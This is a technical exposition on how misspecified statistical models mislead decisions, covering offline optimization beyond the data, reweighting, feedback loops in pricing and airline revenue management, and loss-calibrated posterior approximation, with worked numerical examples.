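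The data on [0, 1] cannot show that the downward line would be better. Suppose the payoff followed the same curve up to x = 1, then continued in a straight line with slope 1/2, reaching 5.25 at x = 10. The data would have the same distribution, but the upward line would now lead to the best action and the downward line to a regret of 5.25. No fitting method can distinguish these two cases from the data. This includes decision-focused learning, which chooses parameters by the true payoff of the resulting actions and so would need the payoff at x = 10.

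A richer family helps only if its shape is right outside the data. With 1,000 observations, the curvature on [0, 1] is easy to detect, and optimizing a fitted quadratic would typically give an input between 1.8 and 2.3, with a regret of about 0.02 or less. If the payoff continued in a straight line after 1, optimizing the same quadratic would give a regret of about 4. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that when the family contains the truth, ordinary maximum likelihood is as good as any method up to a constant factor, even if the density ratio is unbounded. It may still need a lot of data. By their measure of difficulty, predicting well across [0, 10] with the quadratic takes about 93,000 times as many observations from [0, 1] as predicting equally well on [0, 1].

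Predicting the order of designs instead of their values does not solve the problem either. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue for this approach because an optimizer only needs to know which design is better. But the upward line already ranks every pair of inputs in [0, 1] correctly. Lyu and colleagues derive an upper bound on ranking errors that grows with the distance between the data and the near-optimal designs, and they interpret it as an intrinsic limit. An upper bound cannot show that errors must occur, though the two payoff curves above show that some are unavoidable. Lyu and colleagues also trained models with three methods on the worst 60% of designs for a standard test function with three peaks. All three methods made more ranking errors as the comparison included designs farther from the data.

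### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to keep the optimizer near the data. If it can search only [0, 1], it chooses x = 1 and avoids the very poor result at x = 10, but its payoff is 0.25 lower than at x = 2. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling* (2025) describes a similar limit for glider wing design. The optimizer cannot choose a shape whose distance from its 20 nearest neighbors among the training designs exceeds a fixed threshold.

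An input's distance from the data is an imperfect guide to the model's error there. A smooth payoff may stay predictable well beyond the data, but the shop's sales could collapse as soon as its price passes the rival's 12 dollars. Other methods let the optimizer leave the data but lower the model's predictions there, so that it leaves only for a large predicted gain. Choosing how much to lower them again requires a judgment about inputs that nobody has tried.

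The analyst can also limit the number of candidates. Ma and Zhao prove that if a model overestimates at most a fraction p of candidates by more than some tolerance, the winner among N candidates is worth at least its predicted value minus the tolerance, with probability at least 1 − Np. When p is one in 1,000, this gives 95% confidence for a pool of 50 and no guarantee for a pool of 1,000. However, a smaller pool is less likely to contain an excellent design.

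### Reweighting the data

Importance weighting multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by the density ratio π(x)/p₀(x). The weighted average then estimates how well the model would fit data at the inputs the optimizer proposes. As *Stratified Learning* (2021) recounts, Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that the parameters maximizing this average converge to the model's best fit for those inputs.

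Weighting cannot replace missing data. In the example, the payoff rises throughout [0, 1], so if all the observations come from that range, the fitted line slopes upward however the analyst weights them. If one observation in 1,000 instead comes from inputs spread evenly over [0, 10], the ordinary fit still has a slope of about 0.3, and the optimizer chooses 10. Weighting the data to represent [0, 10] evenly gives the line −1.5x + 4.17 and cuts the regret from 16 to 1. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that when the family is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameter for the new inputs, while the weighted version converges to the right one.

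Weighting makes the effective sample much smaller. In this example, observations beyond x = 1 have a weight of 1,000 and the rest a weight of 0.1. A common measure of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an observation's weight, and it gives about 11 for 10,000 observations. *Stratified Learning* notes that the variance of weighted estimates can also increase sharply with the number of input variables. The guarantee from Ge and colleagues for weighted likelihood requires a bounded density ratio, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. If the model family contains the truth, weighting reduces the effective sample size without any benefit.

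An optimizer's proposals change as it searches, so Fannjiang and Listgarten update the weights along the way. Their method, autofocusing, works as follows:

1. Fit a distribution p₀ to the training inputs and use it as the first search distribution. Fit the predictive model by ordinary maximum likelihood.
2. Draw candidate designs from the search distribution. Give more weight to those that the model considers more likely to meet the goal.
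3. Fit a new search distribution to the weighted candidates.
4. Weight each training observation by the new search density divided by p₀ at its input.
5. Refit the predictive model to the weighted observations, and return to step 2.

The procedure uses no new measurements. With enough data in the right places, it could do better on the payoff curve than any single line. If the search distribution is narrow and symmetric around a point m, the weighted line has slope 1 − m/2. The search therefore raises m when it is below 2 and lowers it when it is above 2, and with small enough steps it can settle at 2, the best input. But only about one of the 10,000 observations just described would lie within half a unit of 2, far too few to fit a line there.

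Fannjiang and Listgarten tested autofocusing on the design of superconductors with high critical temperatures, using a dataset of 21,263 materials. They could not synthesize each proposed material, so they fitted a set of decision trees to the dataset and treated its predictions as the true critical temperatures. They then generated training data from a distribution fitted to the 80% of materials with the lowest critical temperatures and trained neural networks on it. On fresh inputs from the training distribution, the networks had a typical error of about 7 kelvin. Without autofocusing, their typical error on designs proposed by six search algorithms ranged from 7 to 27,493 kelvin. The largest error came from CMA-ES, a strong general-purpose optimizer with nothing to keep it near the training data.

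Autofocusing improved the designs from all six algorithms. Among the 20% of designs the model rated highest, the median true temperature rose by 8 to 33 kelvin, depending on the algorithm. One of the best results came from Conditioning by Adaptive Sampling, which also pulls the search back toward the training distribution. Its median rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the share of its top designs that beat every training example rose from 0.1% to 3.8%. Predictions did not always improve when designs did. With reward-weighted regression, the median rose from 43 to 71 kelvin, but the typical error grew from 7 to 13.

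In these tests, Fannjiang and Listgarten raised each weight to the power 0.2, which reduces the variance of the weights but only partly corrects for the shift in inputs. With the full weights, most algorithms still improved, but CMA-ES had no significant gain in temperature. Keeping the search close to the training data also controls the variance. If Conditioning by Adaptive Sampling reaches its intended search distribution, the effective sample size is the number of observations times the predicted share of training inputs that meet the goal, or about 170 for 17,015 observations and a share of 1%. The test results are encouraging for designs moderately far from the data, but the "true" temperatures were themselves predictions, which are least trustworthy for the most unusual materials.

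### Collecting data where the optimizer goes

A single trial at x = 10 would show that the straight line is wrong. The observed payoff would be near −15, while the line predicts 7.5, an error of more than 200 standard deviations of the noise. The trial would also give up 16 in payoff compared with the best action. Raising the limit gradually loses less. Trials at 2 and then 3 have average payoffs of 1 and 0.75, so a few repetitions would show that the payoff has started to fall, and each trial at 3 would give up only 0.25.

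When trials are harmless but expensive, Ma and Zhao recommend testing the model's top choices rather than a random sample of candidates. The analyst repeatedly draws a pool of candidates and measures the one the model rates highest. If 59 top choices in a row are worth roughly what the model predicted, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of future top choices will fall well short of their predictions. With randomly chosen candidates, the number of measurements needed for the same assurance grows in proportion to the pool size, because the test must rule out rare errors that the optimizer would select.

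These measurements show whether winners perform worse than predicted, but not whether the search missed a much better candidate. To check for that, Ma and Zhao compare winners with fresh random candidates. They prove that any reliable test for missed candidates needs more measurements as the pool grows. They tried their comparison on 432 fitted models, using tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate, including 15,625 neural network designs. Across the tasks, the comparison's rank correlation with the models' actual search performance ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, while the correlation for R², the usual measure of explained variation, fell as low as 0.33. Each test applies to only one fitted model and one source of candidates, so the analyst must repeat it after refitting.

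New data can also mislead when the model is used to choose where to collect them. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, study adaptive sampling, which chooses each input to be as informative as possible about the model's parameters. In one simulation, they fitted polynomials to data from a quadratic curve. Adaptive sampling reached good predictions faster than random sampling when the fitted family included quadratics. When they fitted a straight line, it led to worse predictions than random sampling, even after 100 observations. This effect, called active learning bias, was generally larger when the KL divergence between the truth and the best-fitting model was larger.

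In simulated experiments on choices between gambles, the fitted model assumed that people maximize expected utility, while the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account of risky choice. The model again predicted choices less well after an adaptive experiment than after one that picked gambles at random.

Sloman and colleagues found that assuming more noise reduced the bias. In the straight-line simulation, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 nearly eliminated it. The improvement was nearly the same when they kept the inputs chosen under the lower noise level, so it came mainly from the wider predictions rather than better sampling. However, assuming more noise also means that each observation supports weaker conclusions. They also suggest testing the model for misspecification and adding some exploratory trials.

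The payoff curve shows why exploratory trials help. If the analyst assumes a straight line on [0, 10], the most informative inputs are the two ends, 0 and 10. Data from the ends alone lead to the line −1.5x, whose average squared error over the interval is six times that of the best line. Both lines have the same slope and lead to the same action, x = 0, so the bias does not affect this decision. But a line can always pass through two points, so further trials at the ends would never reveal the curve or the better payoff at 2. One trial at x = 5 would reveal the curve, since the payoff there is about −1.25 and the line predicts −7.5.

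## Refitting on data that the decisions produce

A shop that refits its demand model every month learns mostly from sales at the prices its previous fit led it to charge. The new fit leads to new prices, which produce the next month's data. The distortion resembles active learning bias, although the shop sets prices to make money rather than to learn about demand. If the model family contains the truth, the true parameters fit best whatever the shop charges. If the family is misspecified, the KL-closest model can depend on the prices charged, and repeated refitting may settle on a poor price or never settle.

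### A good fit with lasting regret

Esponda and Pouzo (2026) set out the theory of this loop in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. They write K(θ, a) for the KL divergence between the true distribution of outcomes under action a and the distribution under the model with parameter θ. If an agent takes several actions in fixed proportions, the KL-closest models are those that minimize the average of K(θ, a) weighted by those proportions.

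An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under a belief that gives weight only to the models KL-closest to the data the action produces. An equilibrium can also be a mixture of actions, all optimal under the same belief. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent who keeps updating and optimizing settles on one action, that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

One of their examples concerns overconfidence. Suppose a worker's output is

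output = (ability + effort) × return + noise

Her true ability is 1 and the true return is 2, but she is certain that her ability is 3 and estimates only the return. Her payoff is output minus a²/2, where a is her effort, so under her model the best effort equals the estimated return. If she knew the truth, she would choose an effort of 2, for an average output of 6 and an average payoff of 4.

Suppose she starts there and always refits to her latest data. She believes that ability plus effort is 5, so an average output of 6 implies a return of 1.2, and she cuts her effort to 1.2. Output then averages 4.4. She now believes that ability plus effort is 4.2, so she estimates a return of about 1.05. Her effort converges to 1, where output averages 4 and the estimated return is 1. Her payoff there is 3.5, so her regret is 0.5 in every period.

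At this effort, her model gives exactly the right distribution of output, so its KL divergence is zero and no amount of further data at the same effort can show that it is wrong. The model is wrong only about efforts she doesn't make. At an effort of 2, it predicts an output of 5 instead of 6, and therefore a payoff of 3 instead of 4.

Caring about the future does not help her either. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the proportions of a forward-looking agent's actions converge, they too converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, provided that the KL-closest models make the same predictions for the actions in use. The worker sees no point in experimenting because she is already certain of the return.

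### Prices that never settle

In another of their examples, which follows a 1991 article by Yaw Nyarko, a monopolist can charge only 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, which fits the line 42 − 4 × price. The monopolist correctly assumes a straight line but considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from −3 to −3.5.

| Source of the data | Best-fitting line | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
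|---|---|---|---|
| Price 2 only | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |
| Price 10 only | Several, such as 35 − 3.3 × price | 57 | 20 |
| Price 10 in one period out of 36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 67 | 67 |
| (Truth) | 42 − 4 × price | 68 | 20 |

When the monopolist charges only one price, some line in the family fits average sales at that price exactly. But the other price would earn more under that line. Neither price is an equilibrium, so the monopolist keeps switching between them.

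The share of periods at each price does converge. When the monopolist has charged 10 less than 1/36 of the time, the fitted line is so flat that 10 looks better than 2. Each period at 10 makes the line steeper, until 2 looks better again. In the long run, the monopolist charges 10 once in 36 periods and loses 48 in revenue each time, so the average regret is about 1.3 per period.

The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that an agent will reach it. Esponda and Pouzo report that, for a single agent with finitely many actions and outcomes, an action is stable if and only if it is the only optimal action under every belief over the models that are KL-closest when the agent takes it. An agent whose initial beliefs are close enough to those models then settles on the action with high probability. If the agent also assumes that actions do not affect outcomes, every stable action has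 a positive chance of becoming permanent from any initial beliefs that rule out no parameter. When several actions are stable, chance early outcomes can therefore determine whether the agent settles on a good one or a bad one.

A continuous-time equation approximates how the proportions of actions change for an agent who considers only immediate payoffs. In this equation, the proportions always move toward the actions that are optimal under the current KL-closest models. If every solution approaches the same point at a uniform rate, the actual proportions converge to that point, as they do for the monopolist.

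A tiny misspecification can have large effects when an agent collects less informative data as she grows more certain. Suppose that an effort of a succeeds with probability aθ + β, where θ is either 0.2 or 0.6. The agent assumes that β is 0.10 when it is 0.11, and she makes less effort as she becomes more certain of θ. If the true θ is 0.2 and she is nearly certain of it, her effort might be only 0.01. The true success rate is then 0.112. Her model gives 0.102 for the true value of θ and 0.106 for the false one, so the false value fits better and her belief shifts toward it. Esponda and Pouzo cite a proof by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii that such failures can occur however small the error in β.

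### The spiral-down effect

An airline sells identical seats at a low and a high fare, and holds some back for customers who will pay the high fare. The number it holds back is the protection level. Littlewood's rule, a standard way to set this level, is to protect another seat as long as the high fare times the chance of selling that seat at the high fare is at least the low fare. With fares of 1 and 0.7, the airline protects the largest number of seats that it has at least a 70% chance of filling at the high fare.

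This is the right rule when high-fare demand does not depend on the protection level. But some customers are flexible and pay the high fare only when low-fare tickets are unavailable. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, describe what can follow:

1. The airline estimates high-fare demand from past high-fare sales and sets the protection level accordingly.
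2. Flexible customers buy low-fare tickets while they last, which reduces high-fare sales.
3. The airline mistakes the lower sales for lower demand and protects fewer seats on later flights.
4. More low-fare tickets are now available, so more flexible customers buy them, and high-fare sales fall again.

Suppose a flight has 100 seats and three groups of customers, each averaging 50 people. Flexible customers book first, then those who will pay only the low fare, then those who want only high-fare tickets. If the airline protects 95 seats for the high fare, five flexible customers get low-fare tickets, and demand for high-fare tickets averages 95. That demand reaches 90 about 70% of the time, so once the airline has enough data, it lowers the protection level to 90. Ten flexible customers then pay the low fare, and the next estimate leads to a level of 85. The level keeps falling by about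 five at each refit until almost all the flexible customers pay the low fare, and it settles a little below 50. Average revenue falls from about 95 to 83.

An earlier paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), includes a simulation in which low-fare customers book before flexible ones. The best protection level is 95. The revenue manager's initial model gives 70, which would earn about 91. But when the manager updates the level after each flight, using the number of high-fare tickets sold, it falls from 100 to zero, the worst possible level, where revenue is about 71.

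Missing data contribute to the spiral here. Once the low-fare seats have sold out, high-fare sales cannot exceed the protection level, so the manager cannot tell from the records that more high-fare seats would have sold at a higher level. If the manager could count the customers who found no seat, the estimates would lead to the best level, 95. In the first example, the spiral occurs even if the airline counts all such customers.

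In both examples, some customers are flexible, the airline's demand model ignores the effect of low-fare availability, and the airline repeatedly applies Littlewood's rule to the resulting estimates. Kleywegt and colleagues also describe a case where the rule works, in which no customers are flexible, low-fare customers all book before high-fare ones, and the manager observes all high-fare demand.

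### A wrong line that leads to the right price

Refitting a wrong model can also lead to the best decision. In *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, Besbes and Zeevi (2012) study a seller who assumes that demand is a line, α − βp, when true average demand at price p is a curve, λ(p). In each stage, the seller charges the current price p for a while and then a slightly different price, p + δ. The seller then fits a line to sales at these two prices and moves to α/(2β), the price that maximizes revenue under that line.

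Without noise, the fitted line approaches the tangent to the demand curve at p as δ shrinks. It then has the right level, λ(p), and the right slope, λ′(p), and the next price is

p + [λ(p) + pλ′(p)] / [−2λ′(p)]

The numerator is the slope of true revenue, pλ(p), and the denominator is positive because demand falls as the price rises. The seller therefore raises the price when a higher price would increase true revenue, lowers it when a lower price would, and stops only at the price that maximizes true revenue.

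If demand is exp(−p/2), for example, the best price is 2 and the formula reduces to p/2 + 1. Each stage halves the distance to the best price, so a seller who starts at 4.5 moves to 3.25, then 2.63, then 2.31. The line remains badly wrong elsewhere. The tangent at 2 predicts zero demand at 4, where true demand is still 37% of its level at 2.

Besbes and Zeevi assume that demand is a smooth, strictly decreasing function of price, that revenue has a single peak inside the allowed range, and that very large demand shocks are rare. They also require

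λ(p)·|λ″(p)| / (2λ′(p)²) < 1

at every allowed price. The left side measures how far the next price moves when the current price changes slightly, so the condition ensures that, apart from noise and experimentation, each stage brings the price closer to the best one. The left side is always zero for a linear curve and 1/2 for an exponential one. Finally, δ must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that its effect on sales remains visible through the noise.

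If stages grow geometrically and δ is proportional to the stage length to the power −1/4, total regret over T periods is at most C(log T)²√T for some constant C, so average regret per period goes to zero. Besbes and Zeevi cite a proof that no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, even if demand is linear and the seller knows it. The upper bound is not very informative for short runs. With C = 1, it falls below 1 per period only after about 5,500 periods, and maximum demand in their simulations was about 1.

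The simulations were more encouraging. Besbes and Zeevi drew 500 sets of parameters for each of three types of demand curve and let the seller refit to all past data. After 1,000 periods with low noise, the seller had earned 92% to 97% of the best possible revenue with exponential or logistic curves and 91% to 95% with linear ones. With more noise, the lowest average was 80%, for logistic curves.

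A model with only one free parameter can fail. Suppose the seller fixes the line's intercept at 1 and estimates only the slope. The line then passes through average sales at the current price, but its slope is generally wrong. The price can settle only where demand equals half the intercept. For the logistic curve exp(3 − p)/(1 + exp(3 − p)), that price is 3, while the best price is about 2.55. With 4.1 in place of 3 in the formula, the price oscillates around 4.1 without settling, although the best price is about 3.27. Besbes and Zeevi warn that a seller could mistake these swings for changes in demand.

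Old data can distort the slope too. In a simulation with demand exp(−p/2) and an initial price of 4.5, refitting to all past data most often led to a price near 2.75 after 10,000 periods, where revenue is 5.5% below its maximum. When the seller used only data from the latest stage, prices clustered around 2, though they varied more.

### Random price changes

To measure the slope from two nearby prices, the seller needs demand conditions to stay the same while trying both. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, study a seller whose demand also depends on features x, such as the season or the type of product. True demand is

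f(x) + bp + noise

where b is negative. The seller wrongly assumes that the effect of the features is linear, a + cx. The model's error, f(x) − a − cx, then depends on x, and so does the price, because the seller uses the features to set it. Suppose demand in December is higher than the line predicts, and the seller also charges more then. A regression would credit some of the extra demand to the higher price, and so underestimate how much a price increase reduces sales.

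Nambiar and colleagues solve this by tossing a coin in each period and adding a small amount δ to the planned price or subtracting it. Let s be this random change. Since s averages zero and is independent of the planned price, the features and the noise, everything else in demand drops out of the average

E[s × demand] = b·E[s²]

The seller can therefore estimate b by dividing the sum of s × demand by the sum of s², then hold b fixed and fit a and c by least squares. Econometricians call a variable used this way an instrument.

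In a simulation with a true b of −0.90, this method gave an average estimate of −0.91 after 5,000 periods. Ordinary regression without random price changes gave −0.50, the weakest price effect that the seller allowed for. Adding the random changes but regressing demand on the full price also gave −0.50, because the full price still varied with the features. The estimate had to use only the random part of the price.

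If δ, the size of the random price changes, shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), where t is the period number, regret relative to the best linear model grows no faster than √T. Nambiar and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee a slower rate. Regret relative to the truly best prices still grows in proportion to T, because prices based on a linear function of x cannot follow a curved f. In the simulation just described, even the best linear model's prices earn about a quarter less than the best possible revenue.

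Nambiar and colleagues also simulated 35 weeks of pricing for four groups of products, using three years of records from a chain of department stores. Average revenue with their method was 7% to 20% higher than with ordinary regression and no random price changes, and 3% to 20% higher than with random price changes and regression on the full price. The simulations generated demand from a model fitted to the chain's records. That model was linear in price, as the method assumes, so the gains could be smaller if the effect of price were curved or varied with the season.

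### Level and slope

To improve a decision, the agent has to know the slope, meaning how the outcome changes with the action. The overconfident worker and the seller with a fixed intercept correctly predict the outcome of their current action but get the slope wrong. The airline's model has no slope because it treats high-fare demand as independent of the protection level. The monopolist tries two very different prices but allows only slopes between −3 and −3.5, when the true slope is −4.

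According to Besbes and Zeevi, a policy under misspecification seems to need a sufficiently flexible model and data from around the action that currently looks best. Nambiar and colleagues add that some of the variation in the action must be independent of everything else that affects the outcome. The worker could escape her equilibrium if she doubted her ability and varied her effort slightly. Output averages 4 at an effort of 1 and 4.2 at an effort of 1.1, which implies a return of 2, so she would raise her effort to 2. Similarly, the airline could vary its protection level at random and estimate how revenue responds.

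The worker's model already had zero KL divergence on the usual data, so better predictive accuracy there would not have helped. If revenue had a second, higher peak far from the current price, small price variations might not reveal it, and a seller who followed the local slope could settle at the lower peak.

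## Approximating a posterior with the loss in view

Analysts can't compute the exact posterior for most modern Bayesian models, so they approximate it with a simpler distribution, usually one that is close to it in KL divergence. This approximation can lead to a bad action, just as fitting the model to the data can. In 2011, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues proposed loss-calibrated inference, which takes the loss into account when choosing the approximation.

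### A reactor that may be overheating

In their example, a nuclear plant's operator has only noisy measurements of the temperature, θ. Suppose the exact posterior p has two peaks. With probability 0.9 the temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 10, written N(300, 10²), and with probability 0.1 it follows N(400, 10²). If the temperature is above 380 degrees, a running reactor melts down, for a loss of 100. Shutting it down incurs a loss of 5 at any temperature. The probability that the temperature is above 380 degrees is 9.8%, so running has an expected loss of 9.8. This is more than 5, so the operator should shut the reactor down.

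Suppose the operator approximates p by a single normal, q. Variational inference, the most common method, minimizes KL(q‖p). KL(q‖p) is an average over q, so it hardly penalizes q for missing a peak of p. The best normal is almost exactly N(300, 10²), which misses the peak at 400. Expectation propagation, another standard method, is meant to minimize KL(p‖q) instead. As with the shop's demand, the best normal then has the same mean and variance as p, which gives N(310, 31.6²).

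| Distribution | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) | Probability above 380 | Expected loss of running | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 0 | 9.8% | 9.8 | Shut down |
| N(300, 10²) | 0.1 | 4.7 | about 0 | about 0 | Keep running |
| N(310, 31.6²) | 2.6 | 0.83 | 1.3% | 1.3 | Keep running |
| N(310, 43²) | 4.2 | 0.90 | 5.2% | 5.2 | Shut down |

Both KL-closest normals lead to the wrong decision. N(310, 43²) leads to the right one, even though it is farther from p than N(310, 31.6²) in both directions of KL divergence. It still understates the probability of danger by almost half, but the decision depends only on whether that probability is above 5%, the point where running and shutting down cost the same.

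### Regret as a measure of distance

Write R_p(a) for the expected loss of action a under p, and a_q for the action that looks best under q. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues measure the quality of the approximation by

d_L(p‖q) = R_p(a_q) − R_p(a_p)

This is the regret from using q, measured under the exact posterior instead of the true distribution. For the reactor, it is 4.8 for both KL-closest normals and zero for N(310, 43²).

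KL divergence is a special case. Suppose the action is to announce a density h for θ, and the loss is −log h(θ). The best announcement under q is q itself, so

d_L(p‖q) = E_p[−log q(θ)] − E_p[−log p(θ)] = KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q) is therefore the right measure when the task is to report the posterior, just as the log score is suitable when the task is to forecast the data.

Minimizing d_L directly is usually impractical because calculating it requires the exact posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show how much computation this can take in Gaussian process regression, which puts a prior on whole functions. Under squared error, d_L, unlike the KL divergence, depends on where the analyst will need predictions. To save computation, analysts often base the fitted function on only k of the N data points. Finding the KL-best function of this kind takes on the order of k³ + Nk² operations, while the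 only known way to find the d_L-best one takes on the order of N³, as many as finding the exact answer. With 10,000 data points and k = 100, finding the d_L-best function takes about 10,000 times as many operations as finding the KL-best one.

### The loss-EM algorithm

Their practical method, loss-EM, replaces the loss ℓ(a, θ) with a utility U(a, θ) = M − ℓ(a, θ), where M is a constant larger than any loss. Minimizing expected loss is then the same as maximizing log E_p[U(a, θ)]. For any q, Jensen's inequality gives

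log E_p[U(a, θ)] ≥ E_q[log U(a, θ)] − KL(q‖p)

The algorithm raises the right side by improving q and the action in turn:

1. Start with some action a.
2. Multiply the posterior by U(a, θ) and rescale it to a total probability of one. Choose the q with the smallest KL divergence to this weighted posterior.
3. Choose the action with the highest average of log U(a, θ) under the new q.
4. Return to step 2 until the action stops changing.

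The constant M affects the algorithm, although it does not change which action is truly best. As M grows, the utilities become nearly equal in relative terms, and the method approaches ordinary variational inference.

Loss-EM fails on the reactor. If M = 101 and the algorithm starts with "shut down", the utility is 96 at every temperature, so the weighting leaves the posterior unchanged and the best normal is again N(300, 10²). This normal puts almost no probability on dangerous temperatures, so step 3 switches to "keep running". The utility is now 101 at safe temperatures and 1 at dangerous ones, so the next weighting removes most of the peak at 400, and the algorithm stops at "keep running", which is the wrong action. The right side of the inequality is only a lower bound, and raising it may not lead to the best action when q cannot match the weighted posterior.

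Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested a simplified version on Gaussian process classification, which predicts a yes-or-no label from an input. They generated 100 datasets, each with 15 training inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and repeated the experiment ten times. The loss for a false negative was always 1, while the loss for a false positive varied from 1 to 0.05. They compared loss-EM with expectation propagation and with the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution at the posterior's highest point. The score is 0% for decisions as good as those from the exact posterior and 100% for always making the opposite decision. The average scores below are for test inputs from the same range as the training inputs.

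| Cost of a false positive | Laplace | Loss-EM | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 0.63 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 0.38 | 0.25% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 0.19 | 0.99% | 0.84% | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 18.91% | 18.90% | 0.33% |

Loss-EM, which builds on the Laplace approximation, improved on it slightly when the costs were moderately unequal but barely helped when the Laplace approximation was worst. Expectation propagation does not use the loss, yet it did better in every row. With test inputs from [0.5, 1.5], half of them outside the training range, loss-EM was sometimes worse than Laplace, at 1.87% against 1.57% for equal costs. In this experiment, using a better general approximation helped far more than adjusting the approximation to the loss.

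### Later methods and their gains

Those results suggested combining loss calibration with expectation propagation, and Morais and Pillow (2022) did so in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*. A posterior is a product of the prior and one factor for each observation. Expectation propagation replaces each factor with a simpler one and refines them one at a time. Morais and Pillow add a factor for the utility, so every refinement takes the decision into account. In their version of the reactor problem, only their method shut the reactor down, using a normal distribution shifted toward the smaller peak. The ordinary methods and loss-calibrated variational inference kept it running.

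The gains were much smaller in a repeat of the classification experiment on new simulated data. With the same scoring, average scores ranged from 5% to 15% for variational inference and from 0.005% to 0.14% for expectation propagation. Adding the utility factor to expectation propagation lowered its score from 0.010% to 0.006% in one setting with moderately unequal costs and raised it from 0.137% to 0.180% in the most unequal one. No difference between the calibrated and ordinary versions of a method was statistically significant.

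In *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018) extended the variational method to neural networks with a posterior over their weights. A common way to approximate that posterior is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Their objective is the standard dropout objective plus a penalty that depends on the utility, so existing training methods need little change. They applied it to a medical example and to labeling every pixel in images from a driving dataset.

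In these applications the decision is a choice from a short list. In *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) handle decisions that can be any number, such as an estimate or an order quantity. They estimate the expected utility from simulated outcomes and adjust the decisions and the approximate posterior together. Squared error has no maximum, so no finite M exceeds every possible loss. One of their solutions sets M at, say, the 90th percentile of the losses under ordinary variational inference and uses an approximation that still works when a loss exceeds M.

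They first tested the method on a standard dataset of treatment effects in eight schools, with a loss that penalized overestimates four times as much as underestimates. Calibration reduced the average loss on the fitting data by 1%. They then predicted how often 1,000 users of the music service Last.fm had listened to 100 artists. There, calibration reduced the average loss on held-out data by 1% to 4%, depending on the loss, but took about ten times as long as ordinary variational inference.

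Another approach corrects the decisions and leaves the approximate posterior unchanged. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, train a separate model to make decisions from the approximate posterior. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, develop a version for large networks. They object that loss-calibrated inference requires a new posterior whenever the utility changes, which takes a lot of computation and is conceptually odd, since the analyst's evidence has not changed.

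Their method trains a second network to correct the original forecast. The training rewards forecasts that favor outcomes with high utility and penalizes KL divergence from the original. On simulated data where missing a rare positive case carried ten times the loss of a false alarm, the correction lowered the average loss from 0.019 to 0.016 for variational inference, and by 0.001 to 0.003 for two other methods. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.01 across repetitions. The gains were clearer in image classification when a moderate number of training labels were wrong. When a classifier could refer difficult images to an expert, the correction lowered losses at every referral fee they tried.

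The reason this correction works is not obvious. The second network trains on inputs without labels, so this training adds no evidence about where the original forecast is wrong. For a given action, the ideal corrected forecast is the original one multiplied by the utility. The training objective then equals the log of the action's expected utility under the original forecast, so a perfectly flexible network would choose the action that the original forecast already recommends. The measured gains probably come from the network's smoothing across similar inputs or from simplifications in the objective.

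### Which errors in a posterior matter

Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, asks how accurate an approximation has to be for a given decision. An action is acceptable if its regret under the exact posterior is within a chosen tolerance, and an approximation is adequate if it leads to an acceptable action. If the approximation q₀ is inadequate, its repair radius is the smallest KL(q‖q₀) to a distribution q that leads to an acceptable action. If q₀ is adequate, its failure radius is the smallest divergence at which the resulting action is no longer acceptable. These radii resemble the critical radius of Watson and Holmes, but here the exact posterior determines which actions are acceptable.

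For the reactor, N(310, 31.6²) has a repair radius of 0.03 nats, the KL divergence needed to raise the probability of danger from 1.3% to 5%. N(300, 10²) gives danger almost no probability, and its repair radius is 1.55 nats. Both lead to the same regret, but the first is much closer to the right decision. N(310, 43²) leads to the right decision by a tiny margin, with a failure radius of only about 0.00003 nats.

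When the action can vary continuously, Plummer compares how much regret a small change in the action causes with how many nats it takes to produce that change. Suppose q₀ is normal with standard deviation σ, the action is an estimate of θ under squared error, and the current estimate is right. Moving it by h takes h²/(2σ²) nats and adds h² to the regret, so each nat can cause a regret of 2σ². With several unknown quantities, the analyst can rank directions of error by the solutions of

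G·v = γ·J·v

where G describes how regret grows with changes in the action, J describes how many nats those changes take, and γ is the regret per nat in direction v. If the approximation is within ρ nats, an error in that direction can cost at most about ργ. Suppose two independent quantities have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Then γ is 200 for one and 2 for the other. At ρ = 0.05, their errors can cost up to 10 and 0.1, so an analyst who tolerates a regret of 1 can concentrate on the more uncertain quantity.

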